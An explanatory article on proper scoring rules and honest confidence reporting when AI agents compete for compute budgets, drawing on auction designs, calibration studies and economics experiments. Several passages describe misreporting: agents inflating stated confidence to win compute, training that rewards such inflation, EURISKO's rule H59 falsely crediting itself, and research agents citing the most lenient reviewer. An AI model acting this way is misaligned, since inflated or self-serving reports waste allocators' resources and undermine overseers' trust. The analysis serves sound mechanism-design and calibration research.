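# Proper scoring rules and honest confidence reports when compute depends on them

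## When a confidence report decides who gets compute

A confidence report gives the probability that something is true or will happen, such as a forecaster's 70% chance of rain or an AI system's 0.85 that its answer is correct. Statisticians worked out long ago how to reward such reports so that an honest report has the highest expected score. The methods for doing this, called proper scoring rules, base the reward on the report and the outcome. The classic theory assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome and that the forecaster gains nothing from the forecast except the score.

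AI agents, programs built on language models that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, often have a stake in decisions based on their confidence reports. An agent that asks for computing time to attempt a proof or test a new training method may first have to say how likely the attempt is to work, and whoever allocates the time reads the answer before deciding. A higher number improves the agent's chance of getting the time, so the agent has a reason to overstate its confidence.

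The *allocator* is the person or system that divides compute among projects. Compute can be measured in processor hours, but for language models it is usually measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads or writes. The *agent* is the AI system that proposes a project and reports how likely it is to succeed. Economists, who have long studied the same arrangement between employers and employees, call the allocator the principal. The agent usually has better information than the allocator. It may have already sketched a proof, run a first test, or hit a dead end that the proposal leaves out. The allocator could repeat that work, but doing so would use compute that the agent's report was meant to save.

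The agent's *belief*, p, is the probability it assigns to success. Its *report*, r, is the probability it states. The report is honest when r equals p, and *inflation* is the excess, r − p, so an agent that believes 0.15 and states 0.30 inflates by 0.15. Experimenters can't read p directly from a language model, so they use a stand-in. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the confidence a model stated before any payoff was involved, and compared later reports with it.

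Honesty and accuracy are different. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. An agent can report exactly what it believes and still be badly calibrated because its beliefs are too high, while an agent with well-calibrated beliefs can dishonestly inflate every report it makes.

The allocator compares the reported confidence with the *funding threshold*, the success probability above which a project is worth its compute. If a success is worth V and the compute costs c, funding a project with success probability p has an expected value of pV − c, so the threshold is c/V. The cost c should include whatever the same compute would have earned elsewhere, so the threshold rises when compute is short.

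### An auction that runs on stated confidence

Some systems already hand out work this way. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, built an auction in which language models bid for pieces of a problem, and the winner of each piece gets to spend the tokens on it. A planning model first splits a question into subtasks. A short prompt then asks every eligible model to rate, from 0 to 1, its confidence that it can do the subtask correctly, and to answer with the number alone. Software corrects that number for the model's usual overconfidence and turns it into a bid:

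b = p̂^γ − βC

Here p̂ is the corrected confidence and C is the model's cost on a scale from 0 to 1, a mix of price and speed. The exponent γ is at most 1 and makes differences among high confidences count for less, while β sets how much cost matters. The model with the highest bid gets the subtask. By default, β is 0.001, so the corrected confidence almost entirely determines which model wins, and cost does little more than break ties.

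Zhou, Leonardis and Feng used public benchmarks with known answers to build the correction. For each group of similar tasks, the software learns roughly how often a model is right when it states a given confidence, and replaces the stated number with that frequency. For one model, grok-4-1, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.222 to 0.023. The effect on the auction's results, in percent correct, was as follows.

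| Benchmark | One model does everything | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (text and images from scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

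Using raw confidence, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was AIME, where its half-point lead amounts to less than one of the 30 problems. An auction picks the highest bidder, and when bids are unreliable, that is often just the most overconfident one. The last column slightly overstates the auction's benefit, because some of the gain comes from splitting up the question. On MMLU-Pro, splitting alone raises the single model's score from 68.1 to 70.0.

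The prompt in *Agora* offers no reward for winning, so the models had no reason to inflate their confidence, and the overconfidence in the raw numbers is presumably sincere. The correction depends on this lack of incentive. It can learn that a reported 0.9 from some model should be read as about 0.6, but this holds only while the model keeps reporting as it did on the benchmarks, and a model that stood to gain from winning subtasks could start reporting 0.99.

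### Success depends on the budget

A single probability leaves out how much compute it assumes, which matters a great deal for current models. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the security firm Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, then tested up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. They calculated the average score that attempts had reached by each token count, which gives a curve of success against compute. For most of the benchmarks, this score is the share of attempts that had succeeded.

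The curves differ sharply between kinds of work. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, although the gain varied widely between models and the test used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. The gain also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the models learned after each try whether it was correct, and 8.3 points when they did not.

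Models can't complete some tasks below a certain token budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), models solved around 8% of the institute's narrower cybersecurity tasks only once they had 10 million tokens or more. No model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network intrusion that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need.

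An informative report gives a probability of success for each budget. Suppose project A has a 0.30 chance of success with 1 million tokens and 0.31 with 10 million, while project B has 0.20 and 0.45. An allocator that asks only about 1 million tokens will prefer A. The full reports show that 9 million extra tokens add 0.01 to A's chances and 0.25 to B's. If a report can leave out the budget, B's agent can also mislead the allocator without giving a false number, by reporting 0.45 and not mentioning that it requires 10 million tokens.

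The allocator might be able to estimate the curve from a small trial, but AISI lists predicting high-budget performance from lower-budget runs as an open question. It also suspects that extra compute helps less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy, as it is in much research. For now, the agent's own estimate may be the best one available. Once the allocator has fixed a budget, the curve reduces to a single value, the p defined above.

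### What the agent gets out of funding

An agent inflates its confidence report only if it has a motive, or something that works like one. The *private benefit of funding* is what the budget is worth to the agent whether or not the project succeeds. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues give examples from systems in which several models compete for attention, such as exposure for the agent's output, credit that brings it more work later, and a larger quota of queries. In their analysis, the platform hands out these benefits and so knows how large they are, but an allocator may not know this.

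Training could create a private benefit that nobody planned. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior came before a reward. If developers train an agent this way and only funded projects can earn rewards, reports that get a project funded will precede rewards more often than reports that don't. Training will then strengthen the habit of making such reports, even if the agent has no wish for compute.

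An operator might encourage overstated confidence more directly by telling an agent to win as many subtasks as it can, perhaps because the operator charges for the agent's services by the token. Language models do respond to incentives that are only described in a prompt. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues gave models a prompt describing a payoff that depended only on being selected, the models raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, compared with a neutral repeat of the same question.

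Compute may also be worth having almost for its own sake. The AISI curves show that more compute helps with many different tasks, so an agent with almost any goal beyond the funded project could use a bigger budget. This argument is theoretical. It assumes that the agent has such goals, and it is weaker if the allocator can stop the agent from using tokens for anything but the funded project.

In an early case, software rose in priority through false credit without wanting anything. *EURISKO* (1983), by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, described a program that searched for new concepts, and for new rules to guide its own search, in fields from wargaming to chip design. Every rule had a number called Worth, up to 1000, meant to reflect how useful the rule had been. When several rules might apply to a task, the program favored those with higher Worth, other things being equal. One of the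 first rules that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat could not see what was so good about it, so he watched it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture with high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

The repair was awkward because Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify. H59 made no forecasts, so it falsified a track record rather than a confidence report. But the same mechanism makes reward in training a worry. Eurisko gave priority to rules whose names were recorded next to good results, so a rule could get priority by writing its name there without producing the results.

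### A project at 0.30 and a long shot at 0.01

Suppose a project would be worth 100 if it succeeded and needs compute worth 30. The funding threshold is 30/100, or 0.30, and the allocator announces that it will fund the project if the agent reports at least that probability of success. Winning the budget is worth 0.04 to the agent whether or not the project succeeds. This private benefit is in the same units as an accuracy score that the allocator might also award, which gives 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for complete certainty of the wrong outcome. The benefit is therefore small, at 4% of the difference between the best and worst scores.

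Without such a score, even a small benefit is enough to make agents misreport. An agent whose confidence is 0.15 gets nothing for reporting it honestly, but gains 0.04 by reporting 0.30. The allocator then spends 30 on a project with an expected return of 15. Every agent whose confidence is below the threshold has the same incentive, so a report of 0.30 no longer separates good projects from bad ones. An agent whose confidence is 0.50 has no need to inflate its report as long as the threshold is fixed. In an auction like *Agora*'s, an honest report might not be enough, because the agent has to beat a rival's bid, which may also be inflated.

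The same arithmetic applies to a *long shot*, a project with a small chance of a large return. If the compute stays at 30 and the private benefit at 0.04, but success is worth 3,000, the threshold drops to 0.01, and the allocator should fund projects that will fail 99 times in 100. If an agent believes its project has a 0.001 chance of success, the expected return is 3, a tenth of the value of the compute it uses. The agent has to add only 0.009 to its report to get the project funded. In the ordinary case, an agent with an equally poor project would have a belief of 0.03 against a threshold of 0.30, and would have to add 0.27.

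## What a proper scoring rule guarantees and what it assumes

The accuracy score in these examples is one of many *scoring rules*, formulas that turn a report and an outcome into a payment. The simplest rule, which pays a forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened, encourages exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 if she reports those probabilities, but 0.70 if she claims to be certain of sun.

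A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever the agent believes, no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. It is *strictly proper* if the honest report has a higher expected score than every other report. A rule that always gives a score of zero is proper, because lying never raises the score, but it gives the agent no reason to be honest.

### Two strictly proper scores

The best-known strictly proper rule comes from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Let y be 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The *Brier score* is

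1 − (r − y)²

Some authors drop the 1 and treat the squared error as a penalty. This doesn't affect honesty, because adding a constant to a score or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the best report.

An agent with belief p expects to succeed with probability p, which earns 1 − (1 − r)², and to fail with probability 1 − p, which earns 1 − r². Its expected score is therefore

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

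= 1 − p + 2pr − r²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The last line comes from adding and subtracting p². The agent's report affects only the final term, which is zero when r equals p and otherwise lowers the expected score by exactly (r − p)². Honesty therefore maximizes the expected score. An agent that believes 0.15 expects 0.8725 if it is honest and 0.85 if it reports 0.30, a loss of 0.0225. The loss is very small for small misreports. Inflating a report by 0.10 lowers the expected score by 0.01, and inflating it by 0.01 lowers it by 0.0001.

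The *logarithmic score* pays ln r if the project succeeds and ln(1 − r) if it fails. Its expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). As r increases, this changes at the rate p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive while r is below p and negative once r is above it, so the maximum is again at r = p. The scores are all zero or negative, and an agent that was certain of the wrong outcome gets minus infinity. A misreport costs

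p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)]

The two scores penalize errors in small probabilities very differently. Inflating 0.15 to 0.30 brings a penalty of 0.0225 under the Brier score and 0.061 under the logarithmic score. For the long shot in the earlier example, inflating 0.001 to 0.01 brings penalties of 0.000081 and 0.0067. The Brier penalty is nearly 280 times smaller than in the first case, while the logarithmic penalty is only 9 times smaller. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score where it matters whether a probability is very low or extremely low.

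### The curve behind every proper rule

Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest agent with belief p. For the Brier score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1 and has a minimum of 0.75 at p = 0.5.

Each report earns one score for success and another for failure. On a graph with the belief p along the bottom, the expected score from a report is a straight line from its failure score at p = 0 to its success score at p = 1. Under a proper rule, an honest agent always gets the highest line available at its belief, so G, the honest agent's expected score, is the upper edge of these lines. Such an edge is always *convex*, meaning that its slope never decreases as p increases. Each line is tangent to G at the belief for which its report is honest.

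The construction also works in reverse. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule. The tangent to the curve at r gives the scores for a report of r: its height at p = 1 is the score for success, and its height at p = 0 is the score for failure. For example, the tangent to the Brier curve at 0.30 has a height of 0.51 at p = 1 and 0.91 at p = 0, which are the Brier scores for a report of 0.30. For any proper rule, the expected loss from reporting r when the agent believes p is the gap between the curve and this tangent at p. An agent that believes 0.15 but reports 0.30 therefore loses 0.0225 in expectation, because at p = 0.15 the curve is at 0.8725 and the tangent is at 0.85.

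According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy described the proper rules for a finite set of outcomes in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a general version that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature.

A result by Mark Schervish connects proper scores to funding decisions. Suppose an allocator funds a project whenever its reported probability of success is above a threshold q. On a scale where success is worth 1, funding a failure wastes q, and refusing a project that would have succeeded forgoes 1 − q. Apart from technicalities, every proper score equals a fixed maximum minus a weighted total of these losses over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights them by 1/[q(1 − q)], which is about 5 at a threshold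 of 0.30 and about 100 at 0.01. An allocator could put all the weight on its own funding threshold, but the rule would then be proper but not strictly proper, because all reports on the same side of the threshold would get the same score for a given outcome.

Small changes to a score can break the guarantee. Meteorologists often report a *skill score*, which measures how much a forecaster improved on a reference forecast such as the historical average. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

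### What the guarantee takes for granted

The derivations above compare only expected scores, so they assume that the agent cares only about its score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls this assumption patently false in many real uses. For example, a member of a hiring committee might exaggerate the odds that a candidate will go elsewhere, to steer the offer to someone else. An agent that wants its project funded has a similar motive to misreport.

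The allocator must also observe the outcome, y, to compute the score, but it cannot observe whether a project it refused would have succeeded.

Another assumption is that the report doesn't change the outcome. Suppose a confident report attracts help, so that the true chance of success moves halfway from p toward r. An agent that believes 0.60 expects a Brier score of 0.76 if it is honest. If it reports 1, the chance of success rises to 0.80 and its expected score is also 0.80. When reports affect outcomes this way, an agent does best to report 1 if its belief is above 0.5 and 0 if its belief is below 0.5, because scores are higher when outcomes are more predictable. Research projects can have this problem if a higher report brings a bigger budget, which is a reason to set the budget before asking for p.

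*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) compares several strictly proper scores in models where the forecast affects the outcome. Without an accurate model of that effect, it is hard to tell which score will keep reports closest to honest. The calculations also include an audit that penalizes reports for their distance from the true probability. Larger penalties brought the forecaster's best report closer to the true probability, but an allocator that could check that probability would need the report less.

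### Risk aversion and lottery tickets

A *risk-neutral* agent compares only expected payments, so it is indifferent between a sure 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100, while a *risk-averse* agent prefers the sure 50. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how risk aversion affects reports under a Brier score multiplied by 100. An analyst believes a project has a 0.75 chance of success. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 earns 75 either way. If the analyst dislikes risk enough, she prefers the certain 75 and reports 0.5.

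In Liu and Saona's model, the agent values a payment z at −e^(−θz), where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. With payments on a scale from 0 to 1, an analyst whose θ is about 2.3 is indifferent between reporting 0.75 and reporting 0.5, and her best report is about 0.63. Risk aversion moves reports toward 0.5, so a risk-averse agent with a belief of 0.15 would overstate its chances even if it didn't care about funding.

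If the allocator knows θ, it can adjust the payments to cancel this effect. Liu and Saona prove that a rule is proper for such an agent exactly when the quantities e^(−θs), where s is the payment, come from tangents to a positive curve that never bends upward. This is Savage's picture turned upside down. Their transformation turns a Brier score B into the payment

s = −(1/θ) ln[1 − B + Be^(−θ)]

With this payment, the value the agent places on its reward increases linearly with B, so the agent again does best by maximizing its expected Brier score. With payments again out of 100, an honest report now earns the analyst with a θ of 2.3 about 81 on success and 22 on failure. She values that gamble as much as a sure 57, which is more than the sure 49 she would earn by reporting 0.5.

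The adjustment goes wrong if the allocator misjudges θ, so a cautious allocator might want one rule that works for every θ. Liu and Saona show that, leaving aside reports of complete certainty, such a rule either pays the same whatever the report or pays more when the outcome the agent called more likely occurs than when it doesn't. The allocator can therefore learn at most whether the agent's belief is above or below 0.5.

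Paying in lottery tickets avoids this limit. The agent receives a ticket that wins a fixed prize with probability equal to the agent's Brier score. Since the only possible outcomes are winning and not winning, an agent that wants the best chance of winning should maximize its expected Brier score, whatever its attitude to risk. The idea builds on work by Roth and Malouf in 1979, and Hossain and Okui developed it into the *binarized scoring rule* in 2013. The formula above gives the sure payment that the agent would value as much as such a ticket.

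### When people see the incentives

Experimental economists adopted the binarized rule widely. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether it makes people honest. In each of ten rounds, the researchers randomly selected either a red urn or a blue urn. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that it was the red one (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8), then asked them to report that probability. Because the students had just seen the correct answer, the researchers counted any other report as false.

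The prize was $8. A student who reported a probability q that the urn was red won it with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. All the students read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Groups of about 60 differed in what else they learned about the payments.

| What the students learned about the payments | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the probability was not 0.5 |
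|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the procedure, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the exact chances gave false reports almost twice as often as those who knew only that accuracy was best. Another group started without numbers but saw its chances of winning after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

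The payments may explain this. A student who knows that the chance of red is 0.8 can report 0.7 instead. Her chance of winning then falls from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but rises from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Overall it falls only from 84% to 83%, which matches the loss of 0.01 given by the formula (r − p)². This may look like a good trade to someone who wants a decent chance in either case, or who doesn't work out the average. When the probability was not 0.5, 28.3% of the reports from students with full information moved toward 0.5, compared with 5.8% from those with the least information. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, since students' attitudes to risk did not predict their false reports.

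Danz and colleagues estimate that 38% of the false reports under full information came from the task itself, such as confusion about the question. Another 25% came from failing to combine the two chances, and the remaining 37% from something else about the incentives. This distortion can change a study's conclusions. In a second experiment, people competed in groups of four at doing sums, and at the end of the study they rated their chances of having finished in each place. When participants didn't see the payment numbers, men rated their chance of first place about 15 percentage points higher than women who performed similarly. When participants saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points and not statistically different from zero.

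Paying the Brier score in money did no better. 39.2% of reports were false when participants saw the numbers, and 25.6% were false when they didn't. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

These results come from students playing for small prizes. An AI agent might respond differently, especially if it learned from the payments during training instead of reading about them in a prompt. But the penalty for a small lie would be just as weak. Where a rough answer is enough, Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, such as whether a probability is above 30%, because the incentives can then be stronger. An allocator that funds projects above a 30% threshold needs to know little more than that, unless it has to rank them.

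### Paying for a belief worth having

An agent can be honest and know very little. If half of all projects of some kind succeed, an agent that has done no work can honestly report 0.5 and expect a Brier score of 0.75. Better information raises the expected score because the curve G bends upward. Suppose a test run would move the agent's belief to either 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability. Its expected score would then be 0.8125, a gain of 0.0625. If the test uses resources that the agent values at more than this gain, the agent will skip the test and honestly report 0.5.

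The allocator can multiply all the payments by a number large enough to make the test worth running for the agent, but to choose that number it has to know what the test costs the agent. Clemen, in *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* (2002), found that a decision maker needs substantial knowledge of an expert's costs to design the right contract, and saw this as an argument for keeping experts in-house.

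Neyman asks which proper rule gives the strongest incentive to gather information when all the rules pay on the same scale. In his model, an expert forecasts one flip of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Before reporting, she can flip the coin as often as she likes, at a fixed cost per flip. He compares this to weather forecasting, where each extra simulation uses computing time and adds a sample of what might happen. Under the Brier score, the first flip raises the expert's expected score by 1/36 and the second by 1/72. The gains keep shrinking, so eventually another flip isn't worth its cost.

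To put the rules on the same scale, Neyman adjusts each one so that an expert who knows nothing about the coin expects 0, and an expert who knows its exact bias expects 1 on average. When flips are cheap, the expert's average squared error is roughly proportional to the square root of the cost per flip, multiplied by an index that depends on the rule:

∫₀¹ √[x(1 − x)/G″(x)] dx

G″(x) measures how sharply the curve bends at x, and a sharper bend means a larger reward for refining a belief near that point. By this index, squared error is about 9% smaller under the logarithmic score than under the Brier score. The best rule depends on which errors matter. For squared error, a rule that punishes confident mistakes even more harshly than the logarithmic score is nearly optimal. If large errors matter far more than small ones, the Brier score can be nearly optimal.

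Li and colleagues (2025), whose work Liu and Saona extend, require every payment to lie between 0 and 1 and look for the rule that makes the agent willing to bear the highest cost for a piece of information. The best curve is a V with its point at the agent's prior, the belief it held before looking. If the prior is 0.5, the rule pays 1 when the outcome falls on the side of 0.5 that the agent reported, and 0 otherwise. The test run would then be worth 0.25 to a risk-neutral agent, four times as much as under the Brier score. Hartline and colleagues (2023) studied the related problem of an agent that has several tasks, each with its own cost, and chooses where to put in effort.

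The V-shaped rule gives up detail to elicit this effort. Reports of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 all earn the same, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The point of the V is at the prior, which may be far from the funding threshold. If one project in ten succeeds, the prior is 0.10. With a threshold of 0.30, an agent that has worked out its own chance is 0.15 scores no worse in expectation by reporting 0.35.

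## Honest overconfidence and strategic overstatement

A proper score rewards an agent for reporting what it believes, even if that belief is inaccurate. An agent whose report is too high may believe the number, which is honest overconfidence, or may have raised it above its actual belief to get the project funded, which is strategic overstatement.

We can't tell honest overconfidence from strategic overstatement by results alone. Suppose an agent reports 0.77 for each of many projects, and 22% of them succeed. Its Brier scores average 0.526, whereas reporting 0.22 every time would have averaged 0.828. The scores are the same whether the agent believed 0.77 or believed 0.22 and inflated its reports. But only the inflating agent knows that it is giving up 0.302 per project, and a larger payment for accuracy gives it more reason to stop. The sincere agent expects to score 0.823 and thinks any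 lower report would earn it less, so a larger payment gives it more reason to report 0.77. Payment can help this agent only by changing how it forms beliefs, for instance by making it worthwhile to run a test or look up how similar projects ended.

By contrast, a correction learned from past results, like the one in *Agora*, can lower a sincerely reported confidence of 0.77 to 0.22 without changing the agent, but it fails against deliberate inflation.

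### Overconfidence with nothing to gain

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments in which models gained nothing by giving high estimates. In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers warned each model in the prompt that it might have to solve the problem later and that failure would have very bad consequences, so if anything the warning encouraged caution. All the models overestimated their success rates, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

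In the second experiment, a model played a software contractor and received nine offers in a row, with fictional money at stake. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see all its earlier contracts and their results. Barkan and colleagues built the sequences from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, using all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. They adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later. Across all the sequences, half the contracts were winnable, so a model that accepted everything would break even, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per contract.

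Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and kept earning roughly nothing. No model's average estimate fell as low as 50%, even after it had received feedback on its failures.

The contracts also provide a check on sincerity, because the payoff depended on the decision and not on the stated number. A model that inflated only its words would have declined the contracts it privately expected to lose. Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all the decisions fit a simple rule, in which the model accepted when its stated chance was above some threshold and declined otherwise. They also worked out how each model must value money. At the threshold p* the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if its profit so far is w and it values that profit at u(w), then

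p\*u(w + 1) + (1 − p\*)u(w − 1) = u(w)

Solving this for each value of w in turn gives the whole curve u. Every model's curve showed risk aversion, meaning the model took an even bet only when the stated chance of winning was above 0.5.

This supports honest error but doesn't quite prove it. A risk-neutral model that added 0.15 to every probability it stated would also follow a consistent threshold, at 0.65, and would look risk-averse in this analysis. The poor profits are better evidence. GPT-4.1 lost its own imaginary money on contracts it could have declined, which is hard to explain if its private estimates were more accurate than its stated ones.

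In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. An allocator that asked these models halfway through whether a task deserved more compute would have received encouraging answers about many tasks they went on to fail. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

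### A second opinion from the same model

An agent that has spent an hour on a solution may be less likely to find fault with it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. One way to test this is to ask a fresh copy of the model to evaluate the same solution.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict their own success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes across several files. One copy of a model wrote the code. Other copies estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, or after reading the finished code. The estimating copies could look through the files but not run anything.

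| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the work | Estimate from finished code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 61% |

Before any work began, Gemini's average estimate of the chance of success was 99%. The estimates fell during the work, but they fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop was little help in deciding which tasks to stop. Seeing the finished code made the reviewers confident again. One reviewer approved a plausible one-line fix with 85% confidence, although another part of the program would have discarded the fix's result.

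Kaddour and colleagues also had models review code written by other companies' models. GPT rated its own code higher, by 23 percentage points, while Gemini rated GPT's code higher than its own. Estimates were too high in every combination, so models' bias toward their own code can't be the main cause.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the *calibration error*, which is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of reports with similar confidence. The error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the new instruction lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. A statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01.

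That figure makes the corrected reports look more useful than they are. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT's review of the finished code gave a randomly chosen success a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A correction can't add information that the estimates lack, so most of the corrected numbers must lie fairly close to GPT's overall success rate of 35%. They would be honest and calibrated, but with a funding threshold of 0.30 they would give an allocator little help in choosing between projects.

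The problem persists in more recent models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points, because the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell. Research proposals are mostly hard tasks, so this pattern suggests that models will overestimate their success on them too.

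### Research write-ups

There is less direct evidence on research, and it concerns reports that agents wrote after the work. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results and rejected both. Their criticisms included weak experimental design and conclusions that the experiments did not support.

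One agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in ten rounds of revision, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the human experts rejected outright. The agents also consulted outside review tools. They gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

The mild self-reviews look like honest error. Citing the most favorable reviewer is harder to classify, because the agents also had less favorable reviews. They may have believed the favorable one, or learned from human papers that authors mention favorable reviews.

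Either way, an allocator needs someone other than the agent to judge whether a project succeeded. If the agent's own write-up determines the outcome y in the Brier score, an overstated result makes an overconfident forecast look accurate.

### Training on a proper score

Developers can also use a proper score to train the model, by making it part of the reward in reinforcement learning. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence has no effect.

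In pretraining, by contrast, a model in effect maximizes a logarithmic score on the probability it gives to each next token. This may help explain a finding by Xie and colleagues, summarized in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that training on likelihood tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training on rewards tends to produce overconfidence.

The simplest remedy is to reward the confidence report with a proper score. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did this with the logarithmic score in *Rewarding Doubt*. Llama-3-8B answered a trivia question and then, with that answer fixed, rated its confidence from 0 to 10. They rewarded only the rating. To avoid infinite penalties, they treated reports of 0 and 10 as slightly less than certain.

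Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, wanted to improve the answers at the same time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

y − (r − y)²

The table gives the calibration error from both experiments.

| Reward and test questions | Before this training | Trained on correctness only | Trained with a proper score |
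|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: TriviaQA (same kind as in training) | 0.346 | – | 0.023 |
| Logarithmic: MedQA (medicine) | 0.448 | – | 0.115 |
| Logarithmic: CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | – | 0.293 |
| Correctness plus Brier: HotpotQA (same kind as in training) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Correctness plus Brier: average of six other sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Honest overconfidence can therefore shrink a great deal with little loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the Brier term answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained on correctness alone. Damani and colleagues also tried prompting the model trained on correctness to reason about its uncertainty. This lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

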